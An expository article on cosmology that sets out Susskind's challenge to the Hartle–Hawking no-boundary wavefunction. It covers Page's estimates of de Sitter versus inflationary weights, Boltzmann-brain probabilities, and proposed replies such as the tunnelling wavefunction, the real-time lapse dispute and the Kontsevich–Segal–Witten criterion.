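# Susskind's challenge to the Hartle–Hawking no-boundary proposal

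## The no-boundary wavefunction and de Sitter space

In 1983, the physicists James Hartle and Stephen Hawking published the no-boundary proposal, a theory of the initial state of the universe. It assigns a probability to each way the universe could be. Leonard Susskind, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, objected that if the cosmological constant is positive, as it appears to be, nearly all of that probability goes to a huge, almost empty space, where most observers would be random fluctuations surrounded by disorder. In *Susskind's Challenge to the Hartle-Hawking No-Boundary Proposal and Possible Resolutions* (2006), Don Page quantified the argument and listed eight possible replies, but he was not fully satisfied with any of them.

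### Why the universe needs a quantum state

Most laws of physics describe change. Newton's laws give a cannonball's path only if we supply its initial position and velocity. Similarly, the Schrödinger equation describes how a quantum state changes over time but does not fix the initial state. An experimenter can prepare that state in a laboratory, but nobody prepared the universe. Hartle (2022), in *The Genesis of the No-Boundary Wave Function of the Universe*, therefore divided a final theory into two parts, one for the dynamics and one for the quantum state. In a lecture, *Boundary Conditions and Predictions of Quantum Cosmology*, Page (2006) added a third part, which specifies the conscious experiences that occur in a universe with a given state. This part bears directly on Susskind's objection, which concerns what observers should expect to see.

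The early universe was remarkably smooth and orderly, and the dynamical laws alone do not explain why. Horowitz and Thorne (2025), in the memoir *James Burkett Hartle*, recall that some participants at a Cambridge workshop in June 1982 thought inflation, a burst of very rapid early expansion, avoided this problem by erasing all traces of the initial conditions. Hartle and Hawking saw that this could not be true. One can take any universe today, however lumpy, and run the laws backwards through any finite period of inflation to an initial state that would have produced it.

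A particle's wavefunction assigns a complex number to each position, and the squared magnitude of that number gives the probability of finding the particle there. A wavefunction of the universe, Ψ, does the same for each combination of a three-dimensional spatial geometry and the values of the matter fields in it. Time is not an argument of Ψ, so physicists have to recover it from Ψ itself. They usually look for regions where the phase of Ψ changes much faster than its magnitude, a method Lehners (2023) explains in *Review of the No-Boundary Wave Function*. In these regions, a succession of spatial slices fits together into a spacetime that obeys Einstein's equations. The squared magnitude of Ψ stays nearly constant along the succession and serves as the relative probability of that history.

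Lehners concedes that nobody has fully resolved what a probability for a universe means when we can observe only one. Physicists commonly compare the probabilities anyway and ask whether a universe like ours would be typical under them. Both the arguments for the proposal and Susskind's argument against it rely on this approach.

### What Hartle and Hawking sum over

Richard Feynman's path integral gives the amplitude for a particle to travel between two points as a sum over every path it could take, with each path contributing exp(iS/ħ), where S is the path's action. When gravity is included, the sum also runs over four-dimensional geometries. But the histories in the sum need a starting point, which a theory of initial conditions has to supply.

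Hartle and Hawking borrowed a standard method for finding the ground state of a quantum system, letting it evolve through imaginary time. Maldacena (2024), in *Comments on the no boundary wavefunction and slow roll inflation*, illustrates the method with a harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring. Over an imaginary duration τ, the part of the state with energy E shrinks as exp(−Eτ), so after an infinite duration only the lowest-energy part remains. The path that comes to rest at the origin in the remote imaginary past and ends at position x₀ is x₀exp(−τ), with τ measured backwards from the end. Its action gives Ψ ∝ exp(−x₀²/2), the correct ground state in units where the mass and frequency are one.

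Imaginary time also changes geometry. In relativity, time enters the formula for distance with the opposite sign to space. Multiplying time by the square root of −1 removes this difference, so time behaves like a fourth direction of space. Physicists call such geometries Euclidean, even when they are curved. The surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional example. A geometry's contribution to the sum becomes exp(−I), where I is its Euclidean action (with ħ set to one).

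What should stand in for the remote imaginary past of the oscillator? One candidate was infinite flat Euclidean space, but that suits particles that fly in from far away and fly out again, and cosmologists observe the universe from inside. During a visit by Hawking to Santa Barbara in the summer of 1982, as Horowitz and Thorne tell it, he and Hartle realized that they could sum over geometries with no boundary in the past at all:

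Ψ[h, φ] = ∫ Dg DΦ exp(−I[g, Φ])

Here h is the geometry of the spatial slice, φ is the matter fields on it, and the integral runs over all compact four-dimensional Euclidean geometries g, with fields Φ, that have this slice as their only boundary. With two dimensions left out, such a geometry can be pictured as a bowl. The rim is space at one moment, and the bottom is an ordinary smooth point, so there is no edge there that would require initial conditions. Page remarks that "one-boundary" would be the better name.

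Such a beginning is impossible in classical relativity because the theorems of Roger Penrose and Hawking imply a singularity in the past under reasonable assumptions about matter. A Euclidean geometry can instead round off without a singularity. The analogy with a ground state is loose because a closed universe has no well-defined total energy, and so no lowest-energy state. Lehners instead speaks of a state of minimum excitation.

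### Saddles and simplified models

Nobody can carry out that sum in full, so cosmologists keep only a few of the infinitely many variables, typically the radius of a perfectly round closed universe and the value of one matter field that is the same everywhere. Such simplifications are called minisuperspace models, and nearly every number in the dispute comes from one.

They then approximate the remaining sum by its saddles. A saddle is a solution of the field equations, a geometry whose action does not change to first order under small deformations. Contributions from geometries near a saddle reinforce one another, while those from elsewhere tend to cancel, so Ψ is roughly a sum of terms exp(−I), one for each saddle that contributes. Jonathan Halliwell wrote in *Introductory Lectures on Quantum Cosmology* (1990) that one rarely goes beyond this lowest order, which is still largely true.

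### The weight of de Sitter space

The simplest saddle contains no matter, only a positive cosmological constant Λ, a constant energy of empty space that drives expansion. The most symmetric spacetime with a positive Λ is de Sitter space. In its closed form, space is a three-dimensional sphere that contracts to a minimum radius a = √(3/Λ) and then expands again, soon exponentially. The no-boundary saddle keeps the expanding half and replaces the contracting half with a Euclidean cap.

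The cap is half of a four-sphere of radius a. At imaginary time τ from its pole, the radius of space is

r = a sin(τ/a)

which starts from zero at the pole, where the geometry is as smooth as at any other point of the sphere, and reaches a at the equator, when τ = πa/2. From there let time run in the real direction by writing τ = πa/2 + it. The sine becomes a hyperbolic cosine:

r = a cosh(t/a)

This is the expanding half of de Sitter space. The two pieces fit together without a kink because r is momentarily stationary in both at the join.

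The action follows in a few lines. In units where ħ = c = G = 1, the Euclidean action of gravity with a cosmological constant is

I = −(1/16π) ∫ (R − 2Λ) √g d⁴x

plus a boundary term that vanishes at the equator. The curvature R of a four-sphere is 12/a², which equals 4Λ, so the bracket is 2Λ, or 6/a². Half of a four-sphere has volume 4π²a⁴/3. Multiplying these together gives

I = −(1/16π) × (6/a²) × (4π²a⁴/3) = −πa²/2

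The real-time part of the history adds only a phase to Ψ, which drops out of the squared magnitude. The weight of the universe is therefore

|Ψ|² ≈ exp(−2I) = exp(πa²) = exp(3π/Λ)

Page calls this the bare probability, meaning the weight before normalizing it or considering observers. A single weight means little, since an overall constant cancels in any comparison. In *Pair Creation and Evolution of Black Holes in Inflation*, for example, Bousso and Hawking divided the weight of a universe with a pair of black holes by exp(3π/Λ), the weight of a universe without them, to find how often such pairs form.

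The trouble comes from the sign of the action. For ordinary matter, a bigger disturbance usually has a larger positive action, and exp(−I) suppresses it. The action of the four-sphere is negative and becomes more negative as the sphere gets larger, because the volume grows as a⁴ while the curvature falls only as 1/a², so their product grows as a². A smaller Λ means a larger sphere and so a larger weight. The exponent is about 942 for Λ = 0.01 and about 9,425 for Λ = 0.001, so this tenfold decrease in Λ increases the weight by a factor of more than 10³⁶⁰⁰.

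### The weight of an inflating universe

In the usual models of inflation, the energy comes from a field called the inflaton, whose energy density V depends on its value φ. While φ rolls slowly down a gentle slope of V, the energy density hardly changes and acts as a temporary cosmological constant of size 8πV. When the field nears the bottom, inflation ends and the energy turns into hot matter. Cosmologists measure the expansion in e-folds, each of which enlarges distances by a factor of e, about 2.718. Page puts the minimum allowed by observations at roughly 50 e-folds, which stretch distances by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

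An inflating universe has its own no-boundary saddle, again close to half a four-sphere, but with a radius that depends on the inflaton's starting value φ₀. Putting 8πV(φ₀) in place of Λ gives a₀² = 3/(8πV(φ₀)), and the weight becomes

|Ψ|² ≈ exp(πa₀²) = exp(3/(8V(φ₀)))

Papers that use reduced Planck units, in which 8πG = 1, write the same quantity as exp(24π²/V).

Because the field rolls, this saddle is not exactly a sphere. Lehners shows that φ must have a small imaginary part at the pole to be real later. Smoothness at the pole also restricts the allowed histories. In his example, one real number labels them, whereas the classical equations alone leave two free.

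The formula gives less weight to longer inflation. For the textbook potential V = ½m²φ², the number of e-folds grows as φ₀² while the exponent in the weight shrinks as 1/φ₀², so doubling the starting value φ₀ quadruples the e-folds and cuts the exponent to a quarter. V during inflation was enormously higher than the energy density that drives the universe's expansion today, which is why Susskind could compare a large empty de Sitter space with an inflating universe by, in effect, using the same formula twice.

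Maldacena describes a calculation by the cosmologist Alexei Starobinsky that gives the Hartle–Hawking weight without using imaginary time, which suggests that the weight is not an artefact of that method. Starobinsky treated quantum fluctuations during inflation as random kicks to the inflaton, which otherwise drifts down its potential. If the potential has a positive minimum, the field settles into an equilibrium in which the probability of finding it at φ is proportional to exp(24π²/V(φ)). Low V is favoured because a system in equilibrium spends most of its time near the bottom of the potential.

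### Why the proposal attracted support

The proposal has had many defenders despite this formula, partly because it is economical. The action that fixes the dynamics also fixes the initial state, so nothing further has to be put in by hand. The proposal has also produced results, and Page lists six "partial successes", all from highly simplified models. In these models, spacetime with a real time direction emerges from a Euclidean sum. The universe can inflate to a large size, and its density can come out close to the critical value at which space is flat. It expands at nearly the same rate in every direction. Irregularities begin in their quantum ground states, which lets them match the pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, starts low and grows.

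Several of these have the same cause. Hartle explains that departures from symmetry increase the Euclidean action, so the factor exp(−I) makes large departures improbable at the start but leaves small ones that gravity can later build into galaxies. The low initial entropy was perhaps the most important result to Page, because the second law of thermodynamics depends on it and the known dynamical laws do not explain it. He cited it as a reason he was reluctant to abandon the proposal, even though he thought Susskind's objection was very serious.

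Maldacena gives a different reason for taking the proposal seriously. Cosmologists predict the small fluctuations from inflation by choosing the solution that dies away in an imaginary-time direction, as for the oscillator, and the predictions agree well with observation. The no-boundary proposal applies the same procedure to the overall curvature of space, which is the same kind of quantity on the largest possible scale, but gets a badly wrong answer. Maldacena asks why quantum mechanics should be able to predict the fluctuations but not the overall curvature. Anyone who rejects the weight exp(24π²/V) has to say where the extension to the overall curvature breaks down, while preserving the successful predictions for the fluctuations.

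The full path integral does not yet have a sound definition. Page points out three problems. General relativity gives infinities at short distances that the usual methods cannot remove. The Euclidean action has no lower limit, so the sum seems to diverge for a second reason. And no algorithm can decide whether two four-dimensional spaces have the same topology, which makes a sum over all of them uncomputable. In *No Rescue for the No Boundary Proposal* (2017), Job Feldbrugge, Lehners and Neil Turok complained that the proposal had lacked a precise mathematical formulation from the start. According to *Consistent Evaluation of the No-Boundary Proposal* (2026), by Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues, the full integral is still under good control only in toy models with fewer dimensions. Even the simplest saddle has a problem. Squaring Ψ amounts to gluing two half-spheres into a whole one, and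 *A Tale of Two Hartle-Hawking Wave Functions* (2026) discusses a complex phase in the first quantum correction to the whole sphere. That phase is hard to reconcile with reading the sphere as a norm, the total by which one divides to get probabilities.

Even with these gaps, the large weight of empty space is hard to dismiss. The quantum-gravity corrections that Lehners expects shrink as the saddle's radius grows relative to the Planck length, the scale at which the classical picture of spacetime fails. A de Sitter space with a tiny Λ has an enormous radius, so short-distance physics should affect its saddle less than it affects the inflationary one. A better definition of the sum might still exclude the empty-space saddle.

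## Susskind's argument, step by step

Susskind made his objection to the no-boundary proposal in conversation. Page cites it as a private communication of 2002 and describes the argument in his own 2006 paper as an "amplified version" of Susskind's, so the numbers other physicists respond to are Page's. Page also calls Susskind's objection a variant of one Alexander Vilenkin raised in 1985, before anyone knew that the universe's expansion was accelerating.

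### What Susskind published

In a related 2002 paper, *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind took up a different question, namely what a true cosmological constant would mean for the very distant future. An observer in de Sitter space can exchange signals with only a limited region, bounded by a horizon. They treated this region as a sealed box with a finite entropy. Gas that starts in one corner of a sealed box spreads out, but given enough time its molecules will all return there by chance. The region inside the horizon should likewise return repeatedly to something close to any earlier state, which physicists call a Poincaré recurrence. With an entropy of about 10¹²⁰ for empty de Sitter space and 10¹⁰ for the start of inflation, a fluctuation that restarts inflation should take about exp(10¹²⁰) to occur, a number so large that the unit of time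 hardly matters.

The long wait doesn't matter, since nobody is there during it. But other fluctuations also lead to habitable worlds, and they happen far more often. Dyson and her co-authors estimated that about exp(10¹⁰⁰) microscopic states look like the present universe, of which only exp(10¹⁰) could have grown out of inflation. Many more states are habitable but look different. Their example is a universe identical to ours except that its cosmic microwave background is 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. In a normal history, the extra heat would have destroyed the fragile light nuclei early on, so they could survive only by a statistical miracle. But the hotter universe has more entropy, so fluctuations produce it much more often than they produce ours. Dyson and her colleagues wrote that the danger is "too many possibilities which are anthropically acceptable, but not like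 our universe".

They suggested that we may not live in a world with a true cosmological constant, but did not discuss the no-boundary proposal. A year later, Susskind repeated the argument in *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory* and concluded that eternal de Sitter space is impossible in a properly defined quantum theory of gravity. Goheer, Kleban and Susskind reached a similar view by a different argument in *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*. They proved that a finite entropy is incompatible with the exact symmetry of de Sitter space, and argued that no de Sitter phase can outlast its recurrence time. These conclusions do not rule out the no-boundary proposal, so challenging it requires a separate argument.

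### The premises

Page does not number his steps, but they amount to seven premises:

1. The no-boundary wavefunction fixes the relative weights of different kinds of universe.
2. Today's dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, supplies a saddle of its own: a large and nearly empty de Sitter space.
3. This saddle outweighs an inflating universe, by about exp(10^122.44) to at most exp(10^10.6).
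4. Random fluctuations in de Sitter space can form observers.
5. Such observers are extremely rare, but their rarity does not cancel the excess weight.
6. Most of them see no ordered world around them.
7. If a theory makes our observations extremely atypical, those observations are evidence against it.

If all seven are true, the order we see around us counts heavily against the no-boundary proposal.

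### The two weights

Empty de Sitter space has the weight exp(3π/Λ), so calculating it requires a value for Λ. Page used an expansion rate of 72 kilometres per second per megaparsec and a dark-energy share of 72 per cent, both standard values in 2006. These give Λ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹²² in Planck units. The corresponding four-sphere has a radius a of 9.4 × 10⁶⁰ Planck lengths, or about 16 billion light years, and the exponent 3π/Λ is 2.8 × 10¹²², or 10^122.44.

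The weight of an inflating universe is exp(3/(8V)), where V is the energy density of the inflaton at the start. Page's main example is the potential V = ½m²φ². The mass m must be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to match the strength of the fluctuations in the microwave background, and a starting value φ₀ of about 2.8 gives roughly the 50 e-folds that observations require. These values make V about 9 × 10⁻¹² and the exponent about 4 × 10¹⁰, or 10^10.6. This exponent is an upper limit, because inflation may have lasted longer than required, and longer inflation has a lower weight.

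Susskind's published argument uses the same two numbers, rounded more roughly. The entropy of de Sitter space is πa² in Planck units, and its no-boundary weight is the exponential of that entropy, exp(πa²). The entropies of 10¹²⁰ and 10¹⁰ that Dyson and colleagues used are therefore estimates of Page's two exponents. The no-boundary wavefunction gives empty space more weight than the start of inflation, by about the same factor as thermal equilibrium in a sealed box would. This is awkward for a proposal that was supposed to explain why the universe began so far from equilibrium.

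### What an observer costs

An empty universe has no observers, so its large weight does not by itself contradict our observations. Page grants this and asks what observers should expect to see, given that they exist. The answer depends on whether empty de Sitter space can produce observers.

De Sitter space can in principle produce observers, because its horizon gives it a temperature of 1/(2πa), which is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin for today's dark energy. Anything with a temperature fluctuates, and a large enough fluctuation could assemble a working brain with apparent memories. Cosmologists call such an observer a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1895 discussed whether the order around us might be a rare fluctuation in a universe at equilibrium. Ordinary observers instead arise through cosmic and biological evolution after inflation.

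Nobody knows the minimum that an observation requires. Page assumed that a human brain of 1 kg in the right state is enough, and he estimated its probability in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

- A brief brain only has to appear for an instant in a region about 30 cm across, apart from the antimatter that appears along with it. The action for this, in units of ħ, is the mass times the speed of light times the distance, divided by ħ. That comes to about 10⁴², for a probability of roughly exp(−10⁴²).
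- A medium brain has to last 0.1 seconds, long enough for nerve signals to cross it. Its energy multiplied by that time and divided by ħ is about 10⁵⁰, for a probability of roughly exp(−10⁵⁰).
- A long brain is a real thermal object instead of a passing quantum fluctuation. The usual thermal factor is exp(−M/T), for a mass M at temperature T, which becomes exp(−2πaM) in de Sitter space. For 1 kg the exponent is about 10^69.4.

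Susskind was still using the same thermal factor in January 2026. *More About the Spontaneous Breaking of Time Reversal in de Sitter Space* (Susskind 2026) gives the probability of finding a lump of mass M as exp(−2πℓM), where ℓ is the de Sitter radius. The paper is about the direction of time and does not return to the no-boundary challenge. It distinguishes observers from "features", which can be as slight as a couple of photons at about the de Sitter temperature. Features have a probability of order one, while anything heavy enough to make observations is exponentially rare.

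Even the long brain makes no difference to the comparison. Multiplying its probability by the weight of de Sitter space gives

exp(10^122.44) × exp(−10^69.4) = exp(10^122.44 − 10^69.4)

Written out in full, the first exponent has 123 digits and the second has 70, so the subtraction leaves roughly the first fifty digits unchanged. An inflating universe pays no such penalty, because once it has formed, observers can evolve in the ordinary way. Page therefore took the probability of observers there to be of order one, which leaves exp(10^10.6) for inflation. Dividing by the total, he found that the share of observations made in inflating universes is at most

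exp(−10^122.44 + 10^69.4 + 10^10.6)

Requiring a more realistic observer, with a body and a planet, would not change the result. Even for an object with the mass of the Milky Way, about 10⁴² kg, the thermal formula gives a suppression exponent of only about 10¹¹¹. The suppression would match the excess weight at around 10⁵³ kg, comparable to all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, but the formula no longer holds at that mass because it ignores the object's own gravity.

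Page left out two factors that should multiply the probability of a brain: the number of brain states that count as an observation, and the number of places and times at which a brain could form. He assumed their product is far smaller than exp(10⁴²) and so would hardly change the exponent. Including them would in any case only increase the number of fluctuation observers.

He also set aside the related problem that Boltzmann brains should eventually outnumber ordinary observers in our universe, whatever its initial state was, if it goes on expanding for more than about 10⁶⁰ years. That problem arises because a long-lived universe offers so many opportunities for fluctuations. Susskind's challenge does not depend on a long lifetime, because the weight of de Sitter space is so large that a single opportunity for a brain to form would be enough.

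### Why seeing order counts against the theory

A randomly assembled brain could have any experience that its matter can support, and very few of those experiences resemble a coherent view of stars and galaxies. Page expressed this as a conditional probability, P(B|A), where A is the conditions for any observation and B is the conditions for an ordered one. A satisfactory theory should make P(B|A) not too many orders of magnitude below one, because our observations are ordered. If nearly all observers are fluctuations, P(B|A) is roughly the number of brain states with an ordered observation divided by the number with any observation.

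Page gives the example of an observation that contains 1,000 ordered bits. If each bit is equally likely to come out either way, the fraction of observations with that order is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If a rival theory predicts that most observers see an ordered world, one observation of such a world shifts the odds between the two theories by a factor of about 10³⁰¹ in favour of the rival. No reasonable preference for the no-boundary proposal's elegance could make up for that.

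The calculation treats our observation as a random draw from all the observations the theory predicts, a step that some physicists and philosophers reject. The problem remains even if the draw is limited to ordered observations, because in Page's calculation these are much more likely to come from a fluctuation in de Sitter space than from an inflating universe. Someone who accepted the theory and saw a night sky would therefore have to conclude that the sky was probably not there.

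Arthur Eddington had made the general point in 1931, in a passage that Page quotes. He reasoned that if only chance is at work, the universe should at any given date be almost completely disorganized. To meet the objection that nobody could be present in such a universe to notice, he amended the claim to say that a universe containing mathematical physicists should be as disorganized as their existence permits. The real universe contains billions of well-formed galaxies, which is far more order than the existence of a few physicists requires. He concluded that we must admit something other than chance, which he called "anti-chance", and suggested that we "sweep it up into a heap at the beginning of time".

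The no-boundary proposal had seemed to give the early universe the very low entropy it needed, at least in simple models. Susskind argues that those models appeared to succeed only because they left out the saddle with the most weight. Once that saddle is included in the sum, he argues, the proposal predicts a result close to what pure chance would give.

### The version with too little inflation

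Even if the de Sitter saddle dropped out of the sum and fluctuations could never form a brain, the proposal would still have the problem that Vilenkin raised in 1985. Among inflating universes, it gives the most weight to those that inflate least. Vilenkin contrasted this with his own tunnelling wavefunction, a rival quantum state. In the simplest models, the tunnelling wavefunction reverses the sign of the exponent and so favours a large amount of inflation.

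Taken literally, the no-boundary weight favours universes that could not contain anyone. In his earlier paper *Space for Both No-Boundary and Tunneling Quantum States of the Universe*, Page points out that a universe with the minimum amount of inflation would collapse again long before it reached the size we observe. One can exclude such cases, as Halliwell did in *Introductory Lectures on Quantum Cosmology* by ignoring starting values of the inflaton below some very small minimum. He then asked how probable sufficient inflation is among the rest. But excluding the shortest-lived universes only moves the largest weight to those that barely pass the cut.

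Maldacena calculated how strong this preference is. He applied quantum mechanics to the universe up to the end of inflation and treated everything afterwards as a classical apparatus that measures the result. This keeps today's dark energy out of the calculation, although he accepts that a reader may doubt whether the approximation suits the overall curvature of space. In reduced Planck units the weight is exp(24π²/V). To gain one more e-fold, the inflaton has to start higher on its potential by V′/V, where V′ is the slope. The exponent then changes by

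−24π² (V′/V²) × (V′/V) = −24π² (V′)²/V³ = −2/A_s

A_s is the amplitude of the small density fluctuations that inflation produces, and cosmologists have measured it from the microwave background at about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Each additional e-fold therefore divides the probability by about exp(10⁹). Page's exponent for inflation depends on a particular choice of potential, whereas Maldacena's factor assumes only that a single slowly rolling field drove inflation, because it depends on V and V′ only through a combination that we can observe.

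The missing e-folds would show up in the curvature of space. Space in a no-boundary universe of this kind is a three-dimensional sphere, and inflation makes it look flat by making it very large. Cosmologists describe the remaining curvature by Ω_k, whose magnitude is 1/(RH)², where R is the sphere's present radius and H is the present expansion rate. Observations limit this magnitude to about 0.003, so R is at least 18 times the Hubble length, 1/H.

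Maldacena asks why we do not find a value of 0.1 instead. The radius would then be about three Hubble lengths. Since the radius grows by a factor of e with each e-fold, getting from 0.003 to 0.1 means removing

½ ln(0.1/0.003) ≈ 1.75 e-folds

The no-boundary wavefunction therefore makes the more curved universe more probable by a factor of about exp(1.75 × 10⁹), a number with more than 700 million digits. But astronomers would have detected that much curvature long ago.

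Anthropic selection does not remove the discrepancy. It can explain why we do not live in a universe that collapsed too early for observers to exist, but a universe with Ω_k = 0.1 would differ little from ours. Maldacena thinks an anthropic argument is unlikely to rule it out, and its curvature would not obviously stop galaxies, stars and planets from forming. If the no-boundary weights are right, most observers should find about as much curvature as their existence allows, yet we have found none. A larger universe has room for more observers, but this helps little. One extra e-fold increases the volume by a factor of e³, or about 20, while reducing the weight by a factor of exp(10⁹).

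In this version, all the observers are ordinary and see an ordered world, but they measure a different value from ours for one number. The argument assumes that the wavefunction fixes relative weights and that extremely atypical observations count against a theory, but it does not need the de Sitter saddle or Boltzmann brains. A defender who shows that dark energy will decay, or that brains cannot fluctuate into existence, still has to explain why space is so flat.

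## Replies that change the weights of universes

Empty space outweighs an inflating universe by a factor of about exp(10^122.44). Some physicists try to remove this factor by arguing that the no-boundary wavefunction gives empty space less weight than Page calculated, or gives inflation more. This is hard because both weights come from the same formula applied to nearly the same geometry, so a change that raises the weight of inflation usually raises the weight of empty space at least as much.

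### Adding a saddle or removing one

One idea, which Page credits partly to Hartle, is to attach a large four-sphere to the inflationary saddle by a thin tube. A whole four-sphere with today's Λ has the action −πa², twice that of the half-sphere. Attaching one would raise the weight of an inflating universe from exp(10^10.6) to roughly exp(2 × 10^122.44), well above that of empty de Sitter space. But one could attach any number of spheres to either the inflationary saddle or empty de Sitter space. Each would lower the action further, so the action would have no lower limit and the weights would be meaningless.

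Summing only over true saddles might stop this runaway, since a sphere on a thin tube need not solve the field equations. Page then considers whether inflation might have a true saddle with a large four-sphere attached, while empty space has none. The solution would almost certainly vary from place to place, which makes it hard to find, and he knew of no strong evidence for or against it. Unlike most of the replies, this one could be settled by writing down an explicit solution and showing that empty de Sitter space has no similar extension.

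Another option is to drop the empty de Sitter saddle from the sum. Hartle and Hawking's 1983 paper provides a precedent. A three-sphere smaller than the equator divides a four-sphere into a small cap and a larger remainder, and either piece could serve as the saddle. Their preferred method of integration kept only the small cap, although the remainder has the lower action. Physicists may also have to discard some complex solutions, because winding repeatedly around a singularity can make the action arbitrarily negative. So the proposal probably needs some rule for rejecting saddles. Page could not see why such a rule would reject something as simple as half a four-sphere. The rule would also have to keep the inflationary saddle, which has almost the same shape.

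Finally, dark energy might not supply a saddle if it is not a true cosmological constant. Page could not rule this out but saw no reason to expect it. A slowly rolling field that drives today's acceleration would behave like an inflaton at a much lower energy, so the calculation that gives the inflaton a saddle should give this field one too.

Under each of these ideas, inflation has something that empty space lacks: a tube, an extended solution, a place in the sum, or a saddle of any kind. Page found no independent reason for the difference.

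Quantum corrections to the saddles are also unlikely to balance the classical exponent, according to Maldacena. He points out that, for a nearly de Sitter geometry, these corrections amount to the norm of the ordinary vacuum state, which stays constant as the universe expands.

### An infinite range for the inflaton

Page's favourite reply, which he calls the "least unattractive", adds up the weights of the many values φ₀ of the inflaton from which inflation can start. The empty de Sitter saddle has only a single weight. The total for inflation is the integral of exp(3/(8V(φ₀))) over φ₀. If V keeps rising, the exponent falls towards zero and the integrand towards one. Over an infinite range the integral is therefore infinite, and it exceeds any finite weight, including the de Sitter saddle's exp(10^122.44).

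Hawking and Page used this argument in 1986 to conclude that the no-boundary proposal predicts flat space with probability one. If the argument works, it also answers Vilenkin's objection that the proposal predicts too little inflation.

Page worked out what would follow if the range were finite but still large enough. Suppose φ₀ can go up to φ_max. The integral is then about φ_max, so inflation wins only if

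φ_max ≳ exp(10^122.44)

For Page's potential, V = ½m²φ², the number of e-folds is about 2πφ₀² in Planck units. Starting from φ_max gives

𝒩 ≈ 2π exp(2 × 10^122.44) ≈ 10^(10^122.4)

Inflation multiplies distances by exp(𝒩), so the universe ends up with a size of at least about 10^(10^(10^122)) megaparsecs. The rounded figure is the same in Planck lengths, because a megaparsec is only about 10⁵⁷ Planck lengths.

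The main objection is that the integral extends past the Planck density, where the known laws of gravity stop being reliable. With Page's value for m, V reaches that density at φ₀ ≈ 10⁶. If the integral stops there, the high-energy part of the range contributes only about a million. Page replies that a cut-off at the Planck density is ad hoc, because nobody knows what happens above it. The potential might also level off below that density, though perhaps only with fine tuning.

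String theory raises a second difficulty, since some theorists conjecture that the range of its fields has finite volume. Page notes that the conjecture is unproved and may be wrong. The argument's infinite total also depends on the assumption that equal intervals of φ₀ count equally, however large φ₀ becomes.

### The tunnelling wavefunction

One can also switch to the tunnelling wavefunction, whose reversed exponent reverses the comparison too:

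| | Empty de Sitter space | Inflating universe |
|---|---|---|
| No-boundary | exp(10^122.44) | at most exp(10^10.6) |
| Tunnelling | exp(−10^122.44) | at least exp(−10^10.6) |

A brain is unlikely to form in empty space, which reduces empty space's share of observations still further, so almost all observations occur in inflating universes. The weights that the two wavefunctions give to empty space differ by a factor of more than a googolplex raised to the power 10²².

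The usual objection to reversing the sign is that it makes the universe unstable. If the sign also changes for irregularities, large ones become more probable than small ones, contrary to what astronomers see in the microwave background. Vilenkin answers that his proposal in effect reverses the sign only for the overall size of the universe.

Maldacena is not satisfied with this, because if one calculates the probability of tunnelling to a slightly uneven sphere by deforming the geometry used for a round one, the irregularities again come out with the wrong sign. Proposals to avoid this problem impose extra conditions at the point where the universe has zero size. He allows that these conditions may be correct, but they treat that point as special, whereas in the no-boundary geometry it is like any other. Adopting the tunnelling wavefunction therefore means accepting Susskind's conclusion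 that the no-boundary state is wrong.

### A dispute over real time

Feldbrugge, Lehners and Turok (2017), in *No smooth beginning for spacetime*, argued that a careful calculation gives the tunnelling sign anyway. The sum over geometries includes an integral over the lapse, N, which sets how much time passes between the beginning and the final slice. Real values of N correspond to real time and imaginary values to imaginary time. They showed that when Λ is positive, the integral over imaginary time diverges over either half of the range, so they integrated over real, positive N.

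Along that path, every contribution exp(iS) has magnitude one and only its phase varies. Picard–Lefschetz theory bends the path into the complex plane so that the contributions die away instead of oscillating, and determines which saddles matter. Because the magnitude starts at one and only decreases as the path bends, the path can reach only saddles with a magnitude below one. In de Sitter space, the method selects a saddle with amplitude exp(−12π²/Λ) in reduced Planck units, whereas Hartle and Hawking had exp(+12π²/Λ).

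That would reverse Susskind's comparison. Unfortunately, it also reverses the sign for gravitational waves. For a wave of strength χ, where the whole number l is larger for shorter waves and H is the expansion rate, Feldbrugge and colleagues found an amplitude with magnitude proportional to

exp[ l(l+1)(l+2) χ² / (2H²) ]

In "No smooth beginning for spacetime", Feldbrugge, Lehners and Turok found that stronger gravitational waves are more probable, without limit, and that the approximation used to calculate them breaks down. They concluded that neither the no-boundary nor the tunnelling proposal describes a smooth beginning.

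Hartle and his collaborators replied within weeks in *The Real No-Boundary Wave Function in Lorentzian Quantum Cosmology* (Diaz Dorronsoro, Halliwell and colleagues, 2017). They integrated over negative as well as positive N and recovered the original positive exponent, with nearly Gaussian fluctuations that match observations. According to *Approaches To Quantum Cosmology* (2022), they chose this range because an integral over all N solves the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, the gravitational counterpart of the Schrödinger equation, whereas an integral over positive N alone leaves an extra source term. They also denied that the sign of N has to match the direction of time in physical processes.

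The action is infinite at N = 0, so their path has to go around that point through complex values. In *No Rescue for the No Boundary Proposal*, Feldbrugge, Lehners and Turok replied that this path picks up contributions beyond that of the Hartle–Hawking saddle, and that these again leave the fluctuations unsuppressed.

Neither side resolves Susskind's challenge. If Feldbrugge and his co-authors are right, empty space loses its large weight, but the no-boundary proposal predicts a highly irregular universe. If Hartle's group is right, the fluctuations are acceptable, but empty space keeps its large weight.

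### The Kontsevich–Segal–Witten test

A more recent rule for rejecting saddles comes from Maxim Kontsevich, Graeme Segal and Edward Witten. It admits a complex geometry only if a path integral for ordinary matter on it would converge. Janssen (2024), in *KSW criterion in large field models*, gives a simple form of the test. If the metric, the formula for distances, is diagonal with complex entries λ_μ, the geometry passes when

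Σ |arg λ_μ| < π

where arg λ is the angle of λ in the complex plane. A Euclidean geometry has only positive entries, so the sum is zero. Ordinary spacetime has one negative entry, which puts it exactly on the limit. The empty de Sitter saddle consists of one piece of each kind, so the test gives no reason to reject it.

An inflationary saddle is slightly complex throughout and can fail the test. Maldacena found that it passes only if ε ≤ 1/(2𝒩), where 𝒩 is the number of e-folds and ε = V′²/(2V²) measures the steepness of the potential in reduced Planck units. For a given ε, the test therefore allows only short inflation, which seems to be the opposite of what a defender of the proposal needs.

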